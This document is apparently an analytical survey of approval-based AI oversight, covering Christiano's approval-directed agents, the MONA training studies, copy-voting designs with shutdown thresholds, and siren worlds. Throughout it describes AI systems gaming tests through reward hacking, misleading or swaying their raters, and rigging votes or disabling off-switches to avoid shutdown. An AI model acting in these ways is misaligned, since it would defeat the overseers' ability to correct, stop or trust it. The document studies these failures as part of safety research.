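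### Why Christiano expected milder failures

An overseer who rates actions doesn't have to judge the whole future of the universe, so designers can start with a simple agent and an ordinary person. They also commit themselves to less. If Fred would approve of correcting the agent's design or appointing a better overseer, the agent will do it. (If he would rather stay in charge, it will leave him there.)

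Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. An apathetic Fred who barely looks at proposals would get a half-hearted agent, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal might work against him and hide the problem. *Act based agents*, another of his posts, adds that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its users wouldn't approve of being killed. This is less reassuring for other people, since an agent with a rough idea of Stalin could work out that he didn't want to die, but might also learn that he often approved of killing others.

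Christiano answers cousin_it's regress by accepting that approval can't guide every operation. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction, even if the program is an AI that pursues a goal. Designers can choose instructions and rules of thumb that they expect to produce approved behaviour, so the agent needn't think about approval each time. When the agent does make decisions about its own thinking, Christiano wants Fred's approval to guide those too. Fred would presumably disapprove of a search for mistakes in his ratings, so the agent wouldn't carry one out. But Fred can misjudge a line of thought, especially one he barely understands.

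Christiano was unsure whether anyone could build such an agent without giving some part of it a goal, and whether it would be useful without an extremely capable overseer. Examples of what a user approves of are also scarcer than examples of cause and effect. If the builders specify the wrong overseer, that overseer has a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Fred until Fred can no longer correct the mistake. Christiano thought a failed attempt to describe Fred was more likely to produce something useless than another intelligent mind. He worried more about systems that learn approval from examples, because someone else might enter false ones.

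### Approval as a training signal

Researchers have since tested a related method on small problems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for everything its actions lead to, so it can learn to set up a trick in one step that pays off later. MONA, from Google DeepMind, trains the system to choose the action that maximises

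immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will turn out to be, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that trivial code could pass, so it earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards during training but wrote much better programs. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of incentives, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by misleading a human rater. They acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks such as flattery,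 and that it may stop a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they considered the dangers too limited to justify that drawback.

MONA and Christiano's procedure both use approval to train the system, whereas Alexandros's copy checks each plan before the AI carries it out. Unlike Christiano's procedure, MONA also keeps an immediate reward that need not come from the overseer.

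*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model replaces a perfect approver. The test is a game on a four-by-four grid in which an agent should put a block in a hole but can score twice by covering a camera. The learned approver estimates the chance of intended behaviour and subtracts the chance of cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
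|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect approver | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's published data. Heath's own run used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent did not cheat under the learned approver, but this is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed to do anything useful, and a better-trained one might have discovered how to cheat. Heath also attributes the poor result to too little training.

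Steven Byrnes returned to Christiano's idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), although he rejects the chain of assistants as a way to build a very powerful AI. Drawing on a 2018 post by Abram Demski, he contrasts an AI that tries to get a good evaluation later with one whose plans the present human evaluates. If an AI brainwashed a human named Fred, the brainwashed Fred would praise it, but the present Fred would rate the plan badly. Alexandros had used much the same reasoning to protect the designer's copy.

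Byrnes points out that no living person could evaluate all the plans an AI would consider. Someone going about their day considers several plans a second, and useful AI work might require billions or trillions of evaluations, so the AI would need a learned substitute for Fred, which might differ from him. Even an accurate substitute would know only what Fred knows, so neither would understand a new idea in nanotechnology well enough to judge it.

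Byrnes finds a partial human example in pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into believing they are honest too, even if sure the trick would work, because they imagine what the friend would think of it. This suggests that an imagined approver can guide an intelligent mind, though people sometimes go ahead with the trick anyway. A commenter on the post asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what was good. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work and had no plan yet for building an AI with them.

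## Sampled copies, a vote and shutdown below a threshold

If plans need approval only from a copy of one person, everyone else's safety depends on that person. In 2011, a participant in *The Friendly AI Game* tried to remove this dependence by having the AI consult copies of everybody. Each person gets a brain-scanning device, which frequently uploads a new copy of them to a part of the AI called the Manager. The AI submits each possible action to the Manager, which checks for approval from the latest copy of every person "relevant" to that action.

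It isn't obvious who is relevant. A plan to dam a river concerns the people downstream, but it may also concern taxpayers, anglers and anyone who likes the valley. In the entry's proposal, humanity votes on possible definitions of "relevant" when the AI starts and periodically afterwards, and the AI uses the one with the most approval. If no definition wins more than a certain share, the AI shuts down.

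The entry doesn't specify that share, or whether all the relevant people must approve an action or only most of them. The shutdown rule covers only the vote on the definition, so an AI whose plan fails can presumably submit another.

A version that needs less computation would consult a random sample of copies, as pollsters do with living people. Sampling would make the result depend partly on luck, and the 2011 entry doesn't include it.

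### A veto for each trusted person

A forum proposal from 2012 uses a small panel with more power. Its author was in a hurry, because other groups were building AI with no thought for safety and about 155,000 people were dying every day. The author wanted a system that was "Friendly enough" to help people design one fit to run the world, though it wouldn't be fit for that role itself.

The AI first learns to predict human beings from an enormous amount of data, possibly the whole internet. It then builds models of one or more trusted people and uses them to work out what its users mean by an instruction and to judge its own plans. For each plan, the AI predicts how the world would end up and shows this outcome to the models. If any model rejects the outcome, the AI drops the plan.

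Vetoes give some protection against a bad panel member. If Stalin were a member, he could block everything the others wanted, but he couldn't order a massacre without their agreement. Vetoes don't help if the whole panel agrees on something terrible, and the author accepted that the AI would exterminate humanity if its users sincerely asked it to. One reply compared the plan to communist regimes that were supposed to start as dictatorships and later give up power.

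The same reply asked whether something in the simulation might leave the copies unable to vote. This would be more dangerous under a veto than under a rule that requires approval. A copy that crashes blocks the plan if the AI needs a "yes" from every copy, but the plan goes ahead if the AI only checks for a "no".

### The common procedure

The designs share most of their steps:

1. The builders make copies of a group of people, and may update them later.
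2. The AI works out a plan and predicts its results.
3. It selects the approvers, who may be everyone relevant, a random sample or a trusted panel.
4. Each copy studies the plan and accepts or refuses it.
5. The AI works out what share of the copies accepted and compares it with the approval threshold.
6. If the share is high enough, the AI carries out the plan. If not, it tries another plan or shuts down.

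A veto for every member is the same as a threshold of 100%.

Designers also have to decide what counts as acceptance. In a later forum discussion, one participant imagined people reading about the future an AI had planned for them. Some were delighted, some were horrified, and others assumed the computer knew best or showed no interest. Another participant wanted to require active enthusiasm and treat quiet acquiescence as a warning to stop. Suppose 70 copies out of 100 are delighted, 22 acquiesce and 8 refuse. With a 90% threshold, the plan passes with 92% approval if acquiescence counts as acceptance and fails with 70% if it doesn't.

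### How often luck decides the vote

Suppose that 80% of all copies would accept a plan and that the threshold is 90%. The plan would fail if the AI asked everyone, but a sample might happen to contain more supporters than usual. If the AI draws 100 copies at random from a very large population, so that each draw is independent of the others, the chance that at least 90 accept is

P(X ≥ 90) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.57%

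where X is the number of acceptances and the sum runs from i = 90 to i = 100.

That is a small risk for one plan, but a busy AI might submit 1,000 plans with the same level of support. If it draws a fresh, independent sample each time, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0057)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%

and on average about six pass. An AI could also get a single unpopular plan accepted by submitting it again and again, which would take about 175 attempts on average. Designers could forbid this, but they would need a way to tell a new plan from an old one with a few details changed.

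This risk falls quickly as the sample grows. If the AI asks 1,000 copies and needs 900 acceptances, a plan with 80% support has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of passing.

Under a unanimity rule, a larger sample creates the opposite problem. Suppose a plan is perfectly acceptable, but each copy mistakenly vetoes it 1% of the time, independently of the rest. The plan then passes with probability

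0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% with 100 copies

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% with 500 copies

It passes 95% of the time with five trusted people, the number the 2012 design might have. With eight billion copies, it would have an even chance of passing only if each copy made this mistake at most about once in 11.5 billion votes.

This second calculation depends heavily on the copies making their mistakes independently. If all 500 copies misread the plan on the same occasions, they veto it together 1% of the time and let it through the other 99%.

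### Mistakes that the copies share

A large sample accurately shows how the whole population would vote, but the population may be wrong. Suppose 99% of the harmful plans an AI submits have a fairly obvious flaw, and each copy accepts them with probability 20%. The other 1% have a flaw that hardly anyone notices, so each copy accepts them with probability 95%. Assume the copies otherwise vote independently and the threshold is 90%.

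With 100 copies, practically none of the plans with an obvious flaw pass, but about 99% of the plans with the hidden flaw do. With 1,000 copies, virtually all of the plans with the hidden flaw pass. The larger sample is slightly worse because it is less likely to be an unusually perceptive group.

Copies can share a blind spot because the people they were copied from had similar educations or trusted the same experts. The scanning method might also damage every copy in the same way, and all of them may rely on the AI's description of its plan.

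A veto works better against the hidden flaw. If 5% of people would notice it, a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them 99.4% of the time. But if each copy also has the independent 1% chance of error described above, the same rule blocks 63% of acceptable plans. Designers must decide how many acceptable plans they are willing to lose to catch a flaw that few people would notice.

### A vote among language models

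Watts and Sokol tested a related procedure on language models in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026). A model called the generator produces an answer, and several checkers judge it separately. The checkers are instances of one model, but they can reach different verdicts because a language model's output is partly random. If enough checkers approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the generator tries again.

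In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. Each system had six checkers and a stated threshold of four approvals, and ran until it had released 1,000 answers.

| Task | Failures without checkers | Failures among released answers |
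|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 62% | 15.6% |
| Secret password | 22% | 3.2% |

The vote clearly helped, though it still released 156 wrong answers to the maths problem. However, the paper may misstate the threshold. Watts and Sokol predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% with a formula that treats the checkers' votes as independent. With their published approval rates, the formula gives those predictions for a threshold of three approvals, but about 3.7% and 0.35% for a threshold of four. If the threshold was actually three, a stricter vote might have done better than the table suggests.

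Watts and Sokol also prove that failures can become exponentially rarer as a system does more checking, provided the answer most likely to win approval is safe. A mistake shared by the checkers can break this condition. If they like one unsafe answer more than any safe answer, a bigger panel with a higher threshold will favour the unsafe one. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can completely rule this out when the number of possible answers is vast.

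The paper's more cautious estimate is that achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 to 160 times as much as using no checkers. But this relies on only 50 sampled answers per task. If a model gives a particularly convincing bad answer 1% of the time, 50 samples will include no such answer about 61% of the time.

These systems also try again after a refusal. The 2011 design does this when a plan is refused, but not when a vote on who is relevant fails. The maths checkers refused 58% of the answers they were given, so if the system had shut down at the first refusal, it would have stopped on its first attempt more than half the time.

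The experiment shows that a vote can filter out many bad answers even when individual checkers are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about a vote among people, because each task used a single test question and all the checkers were the same model. People have different interests, so a plan can be good for most voters and terrible for the rest.

### When most people approve of harm

In reply to the 2011 entry, atucker objected that the AI would preserve bad practices that most people thought harmless, as they once thought slavery was. CEV might correct such a view, but these copies vote according to their originals' present opinions.

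A high threshold protects only minorities that are large enough to block a plan. Suppose a plan takes 10 units of well-being from one person in ten and gives 1 unit to each of the other nine, so the total falls by 1 unit for every ten people. If people vote in their own interests, 90% accept the plan, and it meets a 90% threshold even though it would harm 800 million people in a world of eight billion.

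One forum comment suggested asking people about decisions without letting them know whether they would personally win or lose, an idea it took from the philosopher John Rawls. In this example, a person who could turn out to be anyone would expect

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

and would refuse. This works if the plan picks its victims at random. If it enslaves one ethnic group, the voters know whether they belong to it. Designers could delete that knowledge from the copies, but this might change how they judge the plan. And someone who sincerely believed that the group deserved slavery might approve whatever their own chances were.

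The rule about relevance could protect a minority better than any threshold. If only the people who would lose from a plan can vote on it, they can reject it however few they are. But the majority defines relevance, and it could decide that only landowners are relevant to plans about land. Tenants would then have no vote on a plan to evict them.

### Taking over the definition

A participant called jschulter described the attack with fake copies in reply to the same entry. The fakes vote to change the definition of "relevant" so that they are the only relevant people, and nobody else then has a say.

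If all eight billion real copies opposed the new definition, an attacker would need 72 billion fakes to win 90% of the vote. But the real copies might not oppose a definition that looks like a technical improvement, such as counting only scans less than an hour old. The attacker would know that only the fakes will meet this condition, and would need very few of them once the definition had passed.

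*3. Uploading*, a forum post about the rights of digital minds, proposes that a person and all their copies share one vote. This would stop Dr. Evil's trillion copies from outvoting everyone, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who invents people, each with different memories. The AI would still need a reliable way to tell whether a scan came from a real human.

Designers might try to protect the vote by fixing the electorate as "all persons", regardless of how relevance is defined. Discussing a different entry in *The Friendly AI Game*, jschulter described how the word "person" could also be attacked by stretching it to cover a huge number of simple artificial minds.

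Real voters could also narrow the electorate. Suppose the AI lets only the people who count as relevant vote on the next definition of who is relevant, and that each time 90% of them vote to exclude the other 10%. In this extreme case, every vote follows the rules, yet only nine people remain after about 200 votes. The process stops there because eight out of nine is less than 90%.

### When people can't agree

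A higher threshold makes these takeovers harder, but it also makes disagreement more likely to stop the AI. In atucker's other scenario, the AI shuts down because people can't agree on anything.

The 2011 design requires agreement repeatedly, so shutdown can become likely over time even if each vote will probably succeed. If votes are monthly and each has an independent 1% chance of producing no acceptable definition, the AI has a 70% chance of shutting down within ten years.

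Designers could let the AI keep the last definition that won enough approval. The AI would then keep running after an occasional failed vote, but an attacker who had captured the definition once could keep it in place by making every later vote fail.

A shutdown after a vote is easier to check than CEV's controlled shutdown, because anyone with access to the records can count the votes. But the count doesn't show whether people disagree about something important or merely dislike the wording of the definitions. The builders might be tempted to restart with the threshold lowered from 90% to 80%, and then to 70%.

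### What counts as off

A shutdown protects people only if everything dangerous stops. In *The Friendly AI Game*'s discussion of the AI that deposits $100 and shuts down, cousin_it asked what would happen to any nanobots (microscopic robots) the AI had already made, which might go on "eating the Earth" after the main computer stopped.

Dorikka, who proposed the entry, defined shutdown as the AI making itself unable to act or calculate until somebody outside restarted it in a particular way. Dorikka also assumed that the AI would control its nanobots and could turn them off. Another participant, roystgnr, pointed out that an order to shut down everything under the AI's control could itself be a disaster, because if the AI ran the hospitals and power stations, it would have to switch those off too.

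Dorikka then suggested that the AI should stop running or writing code and stop sending signals. This leaves the hospitals alone, but also any machine that no longer needs instructions, which might include another AI. In atucker's example, an AI builds a second one before shutting down to protect what it has achieved, and the second takes over the universe as a precaution. Ordinary commitments can also outlast the AI. Johnicholas imagined it leaving its owner with a loan at ridiculous interest and contracts to dispose of toxic waste.

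Designers therefore need a list of what must stop, what must continue and who takes it over. The AI could include this list with each plan, so that the copies approve the shutdown arrangements along with the plan.

### Would the AI risk the vote?

An AI with a goal of its own has a reason to prevent the shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine whose objective is to fetch coffee understands that it will fail if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to live. Russell expects the same from a machine with almost any definite objective.

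In the 2011 design, the vote on relevance works as an off-switch. The copies would presumably refuse an open proposal to disable it, but the AI could avoid losing the vote in less obvious ways. Suppose it drafts the definitions itself while working on flood defences for Fred's village. A fair definition gives the neighbouring villages a say, but it is controversial and carries a 30% risk of shutdown. A vague one is certain to pass. If the AI values good defences at 10 and a shutdown at 0, the fair definition is worth

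0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The AI will therefore choose the vague definition even if this leads to defences it values at only 8. It might also rush its most important plans before the next vote. To prevent both, somebody other than the AI should draft the definitions and set the dates of the votes.

Conitzer explores the opposite approach, in which the AI's main goal is to be shut down and useful work comes second. The builders put the off-button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could get through. A weaker AI can't reach the button, so it does the useful work, while a stronger one switches itself off.

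The goal of being shut down would fit badly with a vote that the AI controls, because the AI could deliberately lose by proposing that only a small, arbitrary group of people is relevant to anything. It would then shut down at once. Conitzer warns that even behind a good barrier, an AI that wants to be off might do damage in the process, for example by starting other AIs to keep it off.

Designers could also make the AI depend on the voters' continued approval. The forum post *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* describes an AI that receives a punishment signal of −1 at regular intervals unless enough of a panel of living people, for example more than 90%, agree to replace it with a reward of +1. The panel should do so if and only if the AI hasn't done anything horrible. The AI would then lose its reward if it killed the voters or avoided the vote.

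On a panel of 20, this rule requires 19 votes, so an AI that wanted to cheat would have to win over 19 people. However, two members with a grudge could keep punishing an AI that had behaved well. A reply to the post lists other ways around the rule. The AI might deceive the panel, change itself to ignore the signals, or decide it could tolerate a period of punishment. The author suggested digital signatures for the signals, and face-to-face interrogations to check whether anyone had corrupted the panellists. These measures would make cheating harder, but they assume that people can detect manipulation by something much more capable than they are.

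### Stopping halfway

A shutdown does little harm when the AI first starts, because nobody depends on it yet, but later it can do a great deal. Suppose the AI has removed the old river banks around Fred's village and is about to build new ones when humanity fails to agree on a definition of "relevant" and the AI shuts down. The village is left with no protection from the river, even though the disagreement may have had nothing to do with rivers.

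The AI could finish the work it has started and accept no new plans. This is sensible for rebuilding river banks, but a plan that takes a thousand years would make the shutdown almost meaningless. Alternatively, designers could allow only plans that the AI can safely abandon at any point. It would then have to build the new banks before removing the old ones, which takes more land and money. Some useful plans, such as difficult surgery, have no safe stopping point.

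Conitzer describes a slower version of the problem, in which an AI works well for years until people depend on it so much that losing it would be a catastrophe. They could go back to an earlier system if the damage from the shutdown wasn't too immediate. In a voting design, people who knew how much they depended on the AI might approve almost any definition to keep it running, so the threat of shutdown would put pressure on them instead of the AI.

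### Copies that exist for one vote

Every vote may also create and end a large number of minds. If eight billion copies each spend an hour on a plan, together they have about 913,000 years of experience, while a sample of 100 has about four days. If the copies are conscious, this is a strong reason to use a sample.

The 2012 proposal predicted that its models would eventually be indistinguishable from uploaded minds, and that the AI would create and destroy them trillions of times. The suggested remedies were to simulate people in much less depth, or to make sure that everyone who signed up understood the sacrifice. One respondent was "a little terrified" by the idea of killing trillions of people as part of the AI's normal operation. As with CEV, simulating people in less depth may make the predictions less accurate.

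It is easier to defend a claim of consent for a few volunteers than for everybody. A volunteer's copy remembers agreeing to the arrangement, although it might change its mind on finding that it is the one about to end. The 2011 design involves scanning every human being, including babies and people who object. If people could refuse the scan, the AI could not consult copies of those who did.

Participants in *The Friendly AI Game* discussed similar worries about an entry by Wei Dai, in which a computer repeatedly runs a model of a volunteer's mind. Wei Dai suggested choosing a volunteer who didn't expect to be bothered by this, and doing a test run to make sure. ESRogs, who had raised the question, proposed checking how a random sample of the running models were doing, perhaps with a tool that could detect suffering, though nobody in the discussion knew how to build one.

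People also disagree about what a copy loses when it ends. The original lives on with all the copy's memories except those of the hour spent on the vote. On one view, the copy loses only that hour, much as a person might forget an evening. On another, the copy became a separate person as soon as its experiences began to differ from the original's, so ending it is a death.

Under the rule in *3. Uploading*, a person and all their copies share one vote and one unit of moral worth, so making and deleting a thousand copies of Fred never involves more than one person's worth of moral concern. The rule is a reasonable way to stop Fred from multiplying his influence, but it fits suffering less well. If each of the thousand copies spent its hour in terror of being deleted, it would be strange to count their fear as no worse than one hour of terror for Fred alone.

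## Why an approved plan can still be a bad one

Even if designers find a fair way to treat the copies and every copy votes honestly, the copies can still accept a disastrous plan. The AI's description may leave out something important, or the copies may share a moral mistake. The AI may have picked the plan out of millions because people overrate it, or reading about the plan may have changed the copies' minds. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a longer description leaves out less but gives the AI more opportunity to persuade the copies.

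### Ten thousand harmless changes

One participant in *The Friendly AI Game* imagined an AI that plans ten thousand tiny changes to the world. Each is harmless alone, but some combination of them adds up to a catastrophe. No human could read the full list of consequences, so the AI has to reduce it to the essentials before submitting its plan. To do that, it must correctly judge which details matter morally, and the participant argued that an AI that can do so doesn't need oversight.

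Another participant disagreed and gave two examples. A mechanic knows that a customer will care about a $200 repair bill, but not whether he would rather have a working car or the money. A waitress may not know whether a customer minds crushed peanuts in his chocolate ice cream, so she mentions them to be safe. He might not care, or he might tell her he is allergic.

The reply is right that it takes less knowledge to see that something might matter than to judge how much it does, so an AI could be good enough to write the summary without being good enough to make the decision. But the waitress mentions peanuts because she has learned that some people can't eat them. If nobody had heard of nut allergies, she would have no particular reason to mention peanuts.

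Caution also makes the summary longer. If Fred spends ten seconds on each of the ten thousand changes, he needs about 28 hours. That might be bearable, but the danger lies in how the changes combine. There are about 50 million pairs, and checking them at one second each would take Fred 19 months without sleep. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take about 5,300 years. The AI therefore has to decide which combinations he sees, and he can't tell whether it left one out because it was harmless or because it missed the danger. He can ask questions, but only about dangers he thinks of himself.

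The AI could make the changes a few at a time while people watch for trouble. This works if the damage builds up gradually. But if the changes are ten thousand new wells, the first nine thousand might have no visible effect and the last thousand might dry up the river.

### Wrongs that look normal

Many people who accepted slavery knew what it involved, so copies of them would have approved plans that relied on it, even if those plans had been described completely. Copies of people today may be just as wrong about something else. Yudkowsky wants an AI to extrapolate far enough to find the ordinary modern practice that people will one day regard as a crime. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and not knowing the basic laws of physics.

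A moral discovery and a mistake in the extrapolation could look the same to people today. Yudkowsky suggests that even a good future might have no private property, or that everyone might become an upload "whether they like it or not". If an AI announced that people's extrapolated selves wanted compulsory uploading, nobody could easily check whether that was true. Yudkowsky denies that CEV has moral authority and doesn't ask people to defer to such an announcement. He says that if he disagreed with CEV, he might have missed something or the extrapolation might be wrong.

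An AI that waits for present approval may let an existing wrong continue, while one that acts on extrapolated wishes may commit a new one. A middle course is to take small steps that people can reverse, and to be much slower to act on an extrapolated "yes" than on a "no". Suppose the AI sees a 40% chance (an invented figure) that schooling is a serious wrong.

| Action | If schooling is a serious wrong | If it isn't | Expected value |
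|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every school | −100 | 0 | −40 |
| Close them all for good | 0 | −200 | −120 |
| Close a few for ten years, then decide | −15 | −5 | −9 |

The trial is the best option because it lets people learn something before they commit. It would lose that advantage if ten years of evidence didn't settle the question, or if people got so used to the new arrangement that they would approve of it whatever its merits. It is also only partly reversible, because reopening a town's school wouldn't make up for the ten years of lessons its children missed.

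Waiting can do permanent harm. While a society studies slavery, enslaved people live and die without freedom. The middle course also needs somebody's permission. Suppose the AI acts only if today's voters accept a plan and their extrapolated selves don't object. If extrapolation corrected the voters' views, this rule would stop the AI from helping to enslave anyone new. But it wouldn't free anyone already enslaved, because today's voters could refuse even a short trial of abolition. To free them, the AI would have to act without the voters' approval or change their minds.

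### Why the top-rated plan is usually overrated

Approvers can be right on average and still go wrong when an AI uses their ratings to choose. Write a plan's rating R as its true value V plus an error E:

R = V + E

Suppose that V and E are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People then overrate some plans and underrate others, without favouring either mistake. If the AI picks the plan with the highest rating, the average results are:

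| Plans compared | Winner's rating | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A plan can be ranked highest because it is good or because it is overrated, and the top-ranked plan is usually both. As the search covers more plans, the chosen one will fall further short of what people expected, but it will still be better than what a smaller search would have found.

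Fresh judges can catch this kind of error. If new people with independent errors rated the winner of 1,000 plans, their ratings would average 2.3 instead of 4.6. Wei Dai's entry in *The Friendly AI Game* includes a similar step. A computer generates very short texts and prints the 100,000 that a model of a volunteer rates most insightful. The real volunteer and the rest of the team then read them in random order, discuss them and correct the model before the next round. The model will have overrated some of the texts, and the team has a chance to notice.

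Bringing in new judges doesn't help with a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose nearly all plans have true values that are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common, and people rate these plans correctly. One plan in a million hides a disaster, so its true value is −100, but everyone rates it 12.

| Plans searched | Chance of including a hidden disaster | Average true value of the top-rated plan |
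|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −59.5 |

Searching through more plans helps at first but eventually becomes catastrophic, even when people misjudge only one plan in a million. People can't see the danger from the ratings, because the disastrous plan gets the highest score anyone has seen.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the law applies to general-purpose AI. Developers can't state exactly what they intend, and training never produces a system that fully satisfies even the objective they state. The mismatch may do little damage at first but can lead to severe failure under strong optimisation. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can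 tell beforehand how much optimisation would cause such a failure, and they want a limit on how far developers optimise these systems. In the example, designers would likewise need to know how common hidden disasters are before they could decide when to stop searching. Maier and colleagues call severe failure plausible as the default, but they don't show that any particular approval scheme would suffer it.

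### Siren worlds

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a future a "siren world" if it seems irresistible but conceals something hideous. In his thought experiment, engineers have imprisoned a malicious AI so well that it can do harm only by choosing which future worlds to show people. If people approve of one, the AI has to create exactly that world. The AI shows a person named Fred a world that looks strange and rather frightening but hints at something deeper. The longer he studies it, the more it seems to confirm his half-formed ideas about a good life, and it resolves every doubt he raises. But it also contains enormous suffering in places too complicated for him to examine.

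Armstrong then argues that a siren world can arise without a malicious AI. Siren worlds are already among the possible worlds, so a search through all of them for the one Fred would like best could find one. He also describes "marketing worlds", which are optimized to impress the inspector but need not hide anything evil. Suppose that one superintelligence looks after people who are free and happy, while another controls a population of puppets. If an inspector compares the two worlds on a scale that both AIs know, the second AI has an advantage, because it can make its puppets do whatever scores best.

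The problem also has milder versions that don't involve puppets. In a later forum discussion, a commenter imagined that devout Christians would choose an eternity of rest and worship, then find it very boring after about five minutes. They would have approved of how the future sounded without knowing how it would feel to live there.

One reader objected that Armstrong had shown only that a highly rated world *can* be terrible, not that it was more likely to be terrible than an ordinary acceptable world. The two numerical examples show that this depends on the kind of error. If errors follow a bell curve, the reader is right and the top-rated plan is the best bet, but if they are rare and enormous, Armstrong is right. His puppets are a reason to expect rare, enormous errors, since an AI has more freedom to make people look happy when it doesn't have to make them happy.

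His remedy is to search less hard. Designers could choose at random from the worlds that people would find acceptable or, as another reader suggested, take the first acceptable one they find. In the example with hidden disasters, if the AI draws plans at random and takes the first with a rating of 8 or more, it picks a disaster about once in 300,000 times, and the chosen plan is worth 9 on average. This method gives up one point compared with the best ordinary plan but removes nearly all of the danger. If the designers require a rating of at least 11, however, only the disasters will pass.

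A weak search still has to examine enough worlds to find a good one. In one exchange, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10¹¹⁰ worlds would then contain about ten billion acceptable worlds and have a one in ten billion chance of including a deceptive one. Because nobody knows the real proportions, we can't say whether a safe sample size exists.

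Armstrong also suggested comparing only the 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) futures that could follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. These futures are more likely to include a good one than the same number of random worlds, because people choose the decisions for their relevance. The decisions must not involve switching on an AI that itself tries to win approval, since that AI would reintroduce the strong search.

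A veto filter reduces the effect in a similar way, because a plan only has to pass, so the AI has no reason to search for the highest-rated one. If a hidden flaw is unrelated to the AI's own goal, the AI will rarely pick a flawed plan from those that pass. But flaws often serve that goal, and the filter doesn't stop the AI from searching for a flawed plan that people approve by mistake. For example, a dam without proper foundations costs less, so an AI whose goal is to save money will look for the cheapest dam that people accept, and may find one whose missing foundations they don't notice.

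### When changing the judge is cheaper

The AI may also get a bad plan accepted by changing the person who judges it. In *The Friendly AI Game*, cousin_it suspected that this might be easier than finding a good plan. cousin_it's reason was that Yudkowsky had persuaded people to let him out in some "AI-box" games, in which he played an imprisoned AI, but had not solved world hunger.

A participant in the discussion of the 2012 proposal, which gave models of trusted people a veto, turned this suspicion into an argument. The models have to explore a proposed world before they can judge it, and exploring it might slowly change what they want until they approve. The argument makes three assumptions:

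1. An AI's plan can change a model's wishes so gradually that the model doesn't notice until it is willing to accept the change.
2. There is some cost, k, for which this is possible whatever the problem.
3. As problems get harder, it becomes more likely that a bad plan together with the cost of swaying the models is cheaper than a good plan:

C_bad + k < C_good

If the AI looks for the plan that takes the least effort among those the models accept, it becomes almost certain to choose a bad one when the problem is hard enough. Suppose that persuading the models to accept a bad plan adds k = 500 units of effort. On an easy problem where a good plan takes 12 units and a bad one takes 11, persuasion brings the bad plan to 511, so the AI chooses the good one. On a hard problem where a good plan takes 8,000 units and a bad one takes 6,000, persuasion brings the bad plan to only 6,500, so the AI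 chooses the bad one.

The participant couldn't prove the first assumption and admitted that the second wasn't obvious. A crowd of affectionate simulated people might seem natural in an AI's presentation of a perfect society, but would look very suspicious in an answer about quantum physics. The argument depends most on the third assumption, which is also uncertain. Good plans may take more effort to produce when problems are harder, but harder problems may also make the approvers more careful and so less easily swayed.

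Another participant replied that the AI in this design wouldn't be trying to sway anyone. A plan would have to do so by coincidence, and the models would reject most bad plans at once. If a man on the twentieth floor wants to leave the building quickly, for instance, they will veto throwing him out of the window. What matters is how many bad plans the models see before they reach a good one. If they see D bad plans and each has a chance p of swaying them, the risk is

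1 − (1 − p)ᴰ ≈ pD

when pD is small. With p at one in a million and D at 1,000, the risk is about 0.1%.

The same participant proposed reducing D with simple rules that reject a plan before the models see it, such as rules against human extinction, screaming and blood, or wires in people's brains. The AI could learn the rules on easy problems first. Such rules can't be persuaded to accept a bad plan. If they removed 90% of the bad plans, the risk would fall to about 0.01%. The models could also check themselves after each plan for signs that it had changed them, although a changed model might no longer object.

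The first participant answered that hard problems would produce too many kinds of bad plans. An easy problem might have three bad plans that rank slightly ahead of the good one, while a hard problem might have a thousand, of which the earlier rules would catch only 300. But if the other 700 sway the models only by accident, the risk is still just 0.07%. The second participant doubted that, as problems got harder, the number of plans to check before reaching a good one would grow exponentially faster than the number before reaching one that swayed the models by accident. They wanted experiments before claiming this with confidence.

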